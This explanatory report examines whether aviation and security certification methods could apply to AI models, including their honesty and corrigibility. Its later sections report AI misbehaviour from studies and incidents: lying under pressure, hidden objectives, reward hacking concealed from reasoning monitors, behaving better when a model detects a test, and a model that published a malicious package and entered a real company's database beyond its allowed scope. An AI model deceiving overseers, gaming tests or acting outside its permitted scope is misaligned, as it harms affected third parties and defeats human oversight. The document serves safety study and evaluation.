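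Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage, so the two worst problems do not arise. The team can test the finished program against the written requirements in the usual way. Planning, version control and quality assurance also work much as they do for other software.

DO-178C lets developers keep settings in a separate data file. Dmitriev and colleagues ruled out treating a neural network's weights this way, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they thought impossible for a large network.

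Their argument does not make the network easier to understand, and it stops working at level C, where the developer must also verify the low-level requirements.

### Learning assurance

For more critical uses, EASA has developed an approach called learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting model has to meet its requirements, perform well on inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerate small disturbances. EASA set out the details in a 2024 concept paper.

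The developer first defines an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera system, these might include ranges of altitude, brightness and blur from vibration. The data must cover the whole domain. If there are only a few numerical conditions, the developer can divide each into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Five conditions with ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations, which is manageable. Images are much harder because nobody can list every possible background. EASA expects that assessing whether the data is complete will require extensive expert judgement in most cases.

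The developer must also record where the data came from, check the labels and divide the data into three sets. The training algorithm uses the first to set the weights, and the developer uses the second to compare and adjust versions of the model. The third is for testing the result. In safety-related applications, it must share no data points with the other two, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general.

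Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In one version, the developer trains and verifies the model in the first V, then puts it on the aircraft's computer in the second and checks that it performs as it did before. The idea came out of a 2020 project by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft.

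EASA also requires the model to stop learning before approval, since a model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the developer tested. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, a frozen network on suitable hardware can always give the same output for the same input. However, its output for a new input is still hard to predict.

Finally, the system needs monitors to detect declining performance and inputs outside the operational design domain. For example, if a camera system trained on daylight images is operating at dusk, a monitor can warn the crew to stop relying on it.

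### How much worse might the model do in service?

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much higher a model's error rate could be in use than it was during development. One formula in the concept paper says that, with probability 1 − δ, the difference is less than

√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible this type of model is. A more flexible model can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. If d is 100,000, N is one million and δ is 0.05, the formula gives 0.55. So if the model was wrong on 1 percent of its training examples, the bound could not rule out an error rate of 56 percent in use. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount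 of data.

A separate test set gives a much better bound because the model's flexibility no longer matters. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent and representative test cases are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. This bound is useful for a system that advises a pilot but useless for flight controls, where the acceptable rate is closer to one in a billion and the developer would again need the impractically long tests that Butler and Finelli described.

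*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports that other researchers accept the general process but object that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. EASA's restrictions reflect the same doubts. It will initially limit networks trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data to level D or below.

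### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The US Federal Aviation Administration began with real products instead of general guidance. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it applies existing rules where they work and settles the remaining questions case by case, starting with low-risk uses. It records its agreements with an applicant in an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a compact neural network. It chose a level D function for the trial, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

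Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment. The agreement shows that an applicant can fit a neural network into the existing approval system, at least at level D. It provides little guidance for level A, where the evidence would have to be far stronger.

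In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics that applicants should set requirements for. The requirements in the last column are invented examples of what the list might mean for a cruise-level network.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Within 1,000 feet of the algorithm's answer in 99 percent of cases |
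| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | No suggestion if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model is in use | Average error below 300 feet |
| Level of confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical estimate | 95 percent confidence in the stated error |
| Sensitivity | How much a change in input changes the output | A 1 percent change in weight moves the suggestion by at most 2,000 feet |
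| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | At least 100 examples in every combination of ranges |

A developer can check requirements like these because the old algorithm supplies the right answer. It may be too slow for the aircraft's computer, but engineers can run it on the ground for as many flights as they like. EASA normally prefers real-world test data, but it may accept a test set produced entirely by an accurate model when the network is meant to imitate that model.

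### Collision avoidance and mathematical proof

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Its original design looks up the advice in a very large table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five possible instructions, from no action to a strong turn left or right.

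Engineers can compare the networks with the table and can also prove statements about how the networks behave. For example, researchers at Stanford University proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

A much smaller invented network shows how such a proof works. Its only input is x, the distance to the other aircraft in kilometres. It has two internal units, or neurons. The first outputs 6 − x and the second outputs x − 4, but each outputs zero instead of a negative number. The network subtracts the second output from the first and advises a turn if the difference is positive.

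Suppose the network must advise a turn whenever the other aircraft is within three kilometres. For every x from 0 to 3, the first neuron outputs between 3 and 6. The second neuron's value would be negative, so it outputs zero. The answer is therefore always at least 3, which means the network advises a turn at every distance in that range, and this can be shown without testing any particular distance.

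Each neuron can be on or off (at zero), so each added neuron can double the number of combinations a proof must cover. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Proof tools rule out most of these without examining each one, but larger networks are much harder to verify. The proof also covers only an idealised network, so engineers still have to check that rounding on the aircraft's computer does not change the result.

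Neither method can show that the original advice was good. If the table contains a bad instruction, a network that copies the table perfectly will repeat it. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the mistake would be in the engineers' requirements. The researchers could prove the left-approach rule only because someone had been able to express "close" and "approaching from the left" as ranges of numbers.

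### A joint standard that is still a draft

DO-178C has worked internationally because the American and European authorities both accept it. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has been developing an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment.

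The committee has missed its publication target. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, reports that an early vote on the draft produced about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

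The first edition will cover models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, for functions up to level C. It will apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. A later edition will cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. There is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

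EASA mainly wants the draft in time for new European rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a model instead of on evaluating the finished model. This objection to the balance between process evidence and product evidence has more force here than it would for DO-178C, because learning assurance has no record comparable to DO-178C's decades of flights.

However, the finished network is hard to examine, which is why EASA turned to the process. A test set measures how often the network is wrong on familiar kinds of input. If the developer forgot to collect images of snow, the test set probably lacks them too, so testing would not expose the gap. A reviewer who studies how the developer collected the data is more likely to notice it. The FAA's list also includes data completeness, so the two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests.

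In November 2025, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and leaves generative AI for later. A second proposal was due in 2026, but EASA (2026) did not mention one when it described its AI work to Asian and Pacific authorities in September.

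In June 2026, EASA opened a draft third edition of its concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present (EASA, 2026). The guidance is expanding to more autonomous systems before regulators have much experience with the simpler ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought the first might be for systems that warn pilots when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of a runway.

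### Trusting the network as little as possible

Another approach is to accept low confidence in the network and make the rest of the system safe enough to cope with its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for this in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* because engineers already build critical systems this way. If a component provides only weak assurance, the system around it should include something with stronger assurance to compensate. They suggest a guard, a separate, simpler program that checks the component's behaviour while it runs and intervenes if necessary.

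They give the example of a nuclear reactor. Its protection system can monitor a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and act if any of them leaves the safe range, without needing a detailed model of the core. A drone could have a similar guard that blocks any turn towards another aircraft's known position. Engineers could develop this guard under DO-178C in the ordinary way, with traceable requirements and readable code.

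They also find no accident of a modern aircraft that was caused by a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. Machine learning makes this verification much harder because engineers do not know in enough detail how the trained model works. A company that relies on the network alone would therefore weaken the part of the process that has worked best.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers for this reason. The company and national AI safety frameworks they examined mostly rely on attacking the model to find problems and then adjusting it. They say this "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse", because safety still depends on the model itself. They are less critical of Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that would check a system's behaviour against a formal specification, but say it too leaves out important steps such as hazard analysis.

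A guard can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a network gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one such case in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous advice gets through about once in ten million hours. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for separately written versions of a program. If the guard and the network share a camera, for example, low sun may cause both to fail at once.

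What a guard can check is also limited, because it has to detect dangerous outputs while being simpler than the network it guards. A few lines of code can compare a suggested altitude with the aircraft's maximum. It is much harder to check a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images. If the network wrongly reports an empty sky, the guard can only detect the error by finding the other aircraft independently. Radar might do that, but a second image-recognition program would need much the same assurance as the first.

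Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers usually do not know where customers will use them or what other components will surround them. EASA's current guidance also limits the benefit of a guard, because it does not let developers assign a lower level to individual items within the machine-learning part of a system.

Aviation has made the most progress with networks that each do one narrow job, where engineers can measure how far each answer is from the right one. An algorithm provides the right answer for cruising altitude, and a table provides it for collision avoidance. For the camera system, people can look at a picture and mark where the aircraft is. Without right answers to compare with, a developer could not bound the network's error rate or check the labels in its training data.

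## Do the methods carry over to a model's honesty or corrigibility?

An examiner cannot check a model's honesty directly, because an honest statement is one that matches what the model believes, and the examiner sees only the statement. Corrigibility is easier to observe, since an examiner can see whether a system stops on command. But examiners cannot safely give a model a real chance to overpower its operators, which is when corrigibility would matter most.

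Common Criteria, DO-178C and FIPS 140 depend on six conditions that chips and flight software mostly meet. The table shows how a trained model compares on each condition.

| Condition | Example from the precedents | A trained model today | Could the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requirement in checkable terms | Sound a warning below 500 feet | Met for plain lies about known facts and for orders to stop, but not for honesty in general | Only partly, because nobody can observe a belief directly |
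| A trace from requirement to artifact | Links from the requirement to a line of code | Not met | Probably, since examiners can inspect every weight |
| A meaningful measure of coverage | MC/DC | Not met | For narrow uses only |
| Development steps known to reduce the fault | Design reviews, proofs | A few promising steps, with doubtful measurements | Yes, through experiments |
| A fixed configuration | One version of a chip and its software | Met for the weights, often not for the instructions, tools and memory around them | Yes, if developers accept the restriction |
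| An object that does not react to being examined | A cipher that works the same way in the laboratory and in use | Not met | Not through tests before release alone |

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made part of honesty checkable. They find out what a model believes by asking about a fact three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent. They then give the model a task that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. A second model identifies which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares those answers.

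A model has lied if it correctly replies to the neutral questions that 11.4 percent of Americans were poor in 2020 but then writes 4 percent in a politician's speech. If it gives 4 percent both times, it is wrong but has not lied.

The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose lie rates they listed, the rates ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also compared 27 models, and that result may hold up longer. Models trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A buyer who took a high score for factual accuracy as a sign of honesty would have been misled.

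Other researchers have since used the benchmark to test remedies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it to test a method that adjusts a model's internal activity. The paper sorts the prompts into six types, including requests to invent statistics and invitations to defend an earlier falsehood.

MASK would still be a weak basis for a certificate. It counts false statements but not misleading omissions, so a medical assistant that kept quiet about a drug's main risk would pass. Its automated judging is also rough, and matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4 percent of 150 examples. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in 27 percent of cases from one that lies in 63 percent, but far too inaccurate to support a claim of one lie in a million tasks.

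A deeper problem is that MASK treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. If a model told the same lie every time, MASK would record a mistake rather than a lie. Tools that read beliefs from a model's internal activity might help, but researchers would have to check them against beliefs they already knew. They can do this with beliefs they have planted in a model, but they then have to assume that its other beliefs work the same way. This part of the problem is therefore one of principle, though it matters more for a model that systematically deceives its examiners than for everyday lies under pressure.

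Corrigibility is easier than honesty to state as a requirement that a laboratory could check. A Security Target might state that an agent takes no further action after an authorised stop message, and the laboratory could check this in a log of the agent's actions. Requirements against evasion are harder to write. The developer could forbid the agent to copy itself elsewhere, hide unfinished work or start a second agent to continue the task, but such a list covers only the methods that somebody has thought of.

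### Looking for honesty in the weights

An examiner cannot point to the weights that make a model honest, just as an aviation engineer cannot point to the weight that detects helicopters. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means, have tried to make this possible, but two leading teams have recently turned to more limited goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

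Lindsey reports more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's production monitors have begun to use such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. When Anthropic investigated a serious incident with one of its models in 2026, evidence from its interpretability tools only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. One tool writes paragraphs of explanation that can include made-up claims, while another only scores single words. The investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

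Some recent findings are more encouraging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that most neurons in the networks it studied have a single identifiable function. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Outsiders do not know whether this holds for leading companies' unpublished designs. Even with a label for every neuron, an examiner would have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an honest answer in a new situation.

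Examiners can find some hidden dispositions without a complete trace. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the quirks of the automated grader used in training, such as a supposed liking for chocolate in recipes. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data. They searched the data, attacked the model with unusual prompts and examined its internal activity, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

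The fourth team's failure alone cannot show that access made the difference, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The researchers had also planted the objective partly through documents in the training data, which the successful teams could find. An unintended disposition might not come from any such documents. Even so, the experiment supports the Common Criteria practice of giving evaluators the design and, from EAL4, the source code. It also suggests that a laboratory might do useful work long before anyone can trace honesty through a network.

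Anyone who holds the file can read all of a model's weights, and no known result rules out a full trace. This condition fails today but could be met later, though Lindsey's account gives no reason to expect a solution soon.

### Coverage without a list of conditions

MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A software, needs few tests because the programmers wrote the conditions in the code. Nobody has a list of the conditions that affect a model's honesty. Testers choose situations from experience, such as the six types in MASK, and may leave out a feature that changes the model's behaviour.

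Anthropic found such a gap after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

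Anthropic's audit before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. It has since added one, and thinks other gaps are likely. Anthropic learned about this gap because real systems were attacked, whereas a flight software team could analyse its code to find a combination of conditions it had missed.

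Searching past records helps, but a search can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then searched 481 million, using an automatic filter to set most of them aside and a model to review the remaining 9.2 million. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. No aircraft maker could review so many decisions in such detail, though the transcripts came mainly from Anthropic's own training and testing.

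Complete test coverage is impossible in principle for a general-purpose assistant, because people will keep using it in situations nobody has listed. A developer could get closer with a model that only transfers laboratory results into patient records. As with aviation's narrow networks, the developer could list the kinds of result, the possible errors and the situations in which the model might conceal an error, then test the combinations, though the resulting claim would cover only that job.

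### Training steps and what they change

Few practices in DO-178C are supported by good measurements. AI developers could do better than aviation here, because they can train a model with and without a particular step and measure the difference.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to consider a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibit covert actions, such as lying to the user or secretly performing badly on purpose. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. These figures are hard to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

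Another experiment shows how a training step can improve the record while making the behaviour worse. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

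Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

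In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run. Aviation rarely gets this kind of controlled comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as a reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A certifier could make that practice an assurance requirement and check compliance against the training records.

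Even without such a penalty, written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

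After the PyPI incident, Anthropic looked for the cause of what it called biased reasoning, the model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no single cause, but it did find that the tendency had become less common in its newer models and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test. This is evidence that a development step can help, but a developer who does not know what causes a fault cannot be sure that the next training run will not produce it.

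There is also no agreement on how much of this work would be enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that DO-178C sets the rigour required for a given risk, whereas developers of the most advanced AI models have no such standard. They analysed seven components of an argument that a model would not help cyberattackers. As in Rushby's example of ten claims, small doubts about the components add up, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each component.

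These figures assume the components are independent and the argument needs all of them, so an argument with several separate lines of support could do better. But Barrett and colleagues chose a relatively easy claim, that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Someone certifying honesty has to argue that the model can be trusted not to deceive even though it is able to.

More experiments could close all of these gaps, but their results will only be as good as the measurements of honesty, which a model can distort if it recognises that it is being tested.

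### What can stay fixed

A developer can freeze a model's weights, copy them exactly and give an evaluator a digital fingerprint that identifies the file. Because every copy is identical, a model suits certification better in this respect than many physical products. An evaluator can also restart the model from any point in a task hundreds of times and measure how often it makes each choice. Its choices may vary between runs because developers usually build in some randomness.

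Anthropic applied this method to the PyPI incident by replaying Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the malicious package, with the evidence changed. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's output stated that it was real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. The model still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent of runs, much as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Air accident investigators cannot replay a pilot's decision in this way.

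The same experiments show why a certificate for the weights alone would mean little. Anthropic added a reminder that the model should deal only with the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. This comes close to a measurement of corrigibility, although the reminder restricted the task and did not order a shutdown. An evaluator who tested the model only with fresh instructions would have greatly overestimated how often it followed them three turns later.

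The certified configuration would therefore have to include the deploying company's instructions, the tools the model can use, the memory it keeps and the length of its tasks. A developer can fix all of these in a Security Target, as Infineon did for the software and conditions of use of its chips. Many customers would dislike the restriction, because they buy a general-purpose model to change what it does.

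Updates also complicate certification because they can change a model's behavior. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Another update could make the behavior worse. DO-178C lets developers keep old evidence by tracing which parts of the program a change affects. Without a similar trace through a model's weights, an evaluator cannot tell what further training has left unchanged and would have to repeat the tests. This is practical for automated tests but much less so for months of expert work.

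### Products that recognise their tests

From model year 2009 onwards, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. Nobody steers a car while it is being tested on a laboratory's rollers. When the signs matched a test, the software switched on the full emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

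Repeating the official test could not have exposed Volkswagen's deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road with portable equipment. The engineers found that two Volkswagens exceeded the legal limit by 5 to 35 times, although the same cars passed in a California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the authorities made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

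Contag and colleagues later studied the engine software itself and located the code that recognised the test (*How They Did It*, 2017). They could find it because engineers had written it explicitly. A model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone writing such code or wanting that result.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given a random pair of one test and one real example, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents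 at work than on chats.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, but a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved differently. Nanda and colleagues recount that Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in it. The model had become better at noticing tests, and when it noticed one it chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The suppression may have changed other things too, so 8 percent does not measure behaviour in real use, but the rise does show that the score of zero was misleading.

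Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, the measured rate will be (1 − a)r. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a measured rate of 0.4 percent could mean a true rate of 4 percent.

Anti-scheming training could have left o3's true rate of covert actions at 13 percent and still produced a measured rate of 0.4 percent, if the original model recognised no tests and the trained one recognised 97 percent of them. That assumption is extreme, but Schoen and colleagues showed experimentally that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. They acknowledged that test awareness might explain part of the improvement.

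In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was in a real setting but kept calling it a simulation, the reverse of the usual worry. Other copies of the model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the systems were real for about 1 percent of its actions. If the model is more willing to do harm when it thinks nothing is real, a test may make it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's later simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to real systems.

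Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which could detect an emissions test, a frozen model cannot tell an exact copy of a real conversation from the original, because the input is identical. Replaying real conversations, with their users' permission, is therefore a fair test of how a model behaves in ordinary use. The replay stops being exact once the model does something new, because the evaluator then has to invent what happens next.

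Evaluators can also sample the model's work after release, as the engineers in West Virginia did when they took their equipment onto the road. Judging whether a real answer was a lie is harder than measuring exhaust gas, but for everyday dishonesty the difficulty is mostly practical. Rare and dangerous opportunities pose a problem in principle, because evaluators cannot safely give a model a real chance to disable all oversight. They must simulate one, and they cannot prove that the model will fail to notice.

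### What a laboratory could use today

Some methods from the three regimes would work without a solution to these problems. Common Criteria's attack scoring needs only the product and a record of the effort spent breaking it. Suppose an expert takes more than a month to find a prompt that makes a shop's AI assistant lie about refunds. Under the smart card tables, the time and the expertise add five points each, and an ordinary computer adds at most three. Using the prompt adds no points, because anyone can paste it in a few seconds. The total is at most 13, below the 16 points needed for even Basic resistance.

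That verdict may be too harsh for a model, because its developer can block a known prompt for every customer at once, while a smart card keeps its weakness. A scheme for AI would need its own scoring tables, and perhaps credit for quick repairs. The score would also measure only how well the model resists attacks by other people. Mythos 5 published malicious software without anyone tricking it into doing so, so an attack score would have revealed little about that danger.

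Monitors outside the model may be easier to assess than its dispositions. Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its cyberattack classifiers, which it had switched off for these exercises, would have blocked all three. Monitors that evaluate the model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A laboratory could repeat such trials without access to the weights and report the share of known attacks that each monitor stops.

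Independent review does not depend on readable code either. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had replayed the decisions and questioned the models at different points in the record. It withdrew the earlier explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It has published the full PyPI transcript and agreed to give the evaluator METR access to staff and records so that outsiders can check the new explanation.

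## What would a graded certificate for an AI model or its developer say?

A certificate for an AI model would describe how the model behaves in a given setting and how thoroughly assessors had checked that behavior. A certificate for its developer would state whether the company's safety work matches its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) already proposes a set of grades for developer certificates.

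### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in its findings.

The audits would cover the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and never learn of an internal model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when another program splits the task into innocent-looking steps. Thieves who copy the model's weights can run it without the safeguards the auditor examined.

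| Level | Time and main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
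| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

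The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels were based on heavy investment beginning soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-4 records would depend on cryptography, so the December 2026 announcements of weaknesses in algorithms now in use make the last gap in the table seem a less remote concern.

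The lower levels resemble those of Common Criteria. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, much as a laboratory at EAL2 checks a sample of the developer's tests. Auditors get full access to the models only at AAL-3, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory gets the source code at EAL4, which many ordinary commercial products reach.

A higher AAL, like a higher EAL, means more confidence in the finding, not a better finding. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a company advertised only "AAL-3", buyers would learn nothing about its safety, so they need to know the finding as well as the level.

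### Deception by the company and deception by the model

The top level, AAL-4, guards against a company that tries to deceive its auditors. It may not expose a model that misleads its own developer by behaving well only when it detects a test. The company could show the auditors every training run, log and email, and they could truthfully report at AAL-4 that it had hidden nothing. They might still know no more than the company does about how the model behaves when it detects no test.

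The two problems overlap a little. At AAL-2, auditors look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Deeper access also helps them find a model's hidden dispositions, as it seemed to help the teams that searched for a planted objective. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit may miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. A buyer who saw an AAL on a certificate of honesty would mainly learn how far to trust the developer's evidence.

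### What safety cases and quality ratings would add

A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. Unlike an AAL, it explains why the evidence supports the claim. The two are complementary, since AAL-2 auditors would receive the company's safety cases and check most or all of each one.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the writer of a safety case can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. A developer might claim that its system poses no risk of cyberattack, but few people might believe the argument. It might instead claim only that the chance of an attack costing more than a stated sum is below a stated limit, which is easier to support. They compare confidence in such a claim to a weather forecaster's record. A forecaster whose predictions of sun come true 19 times in 20 can attach 95 percent confidence to a forecast of sun.

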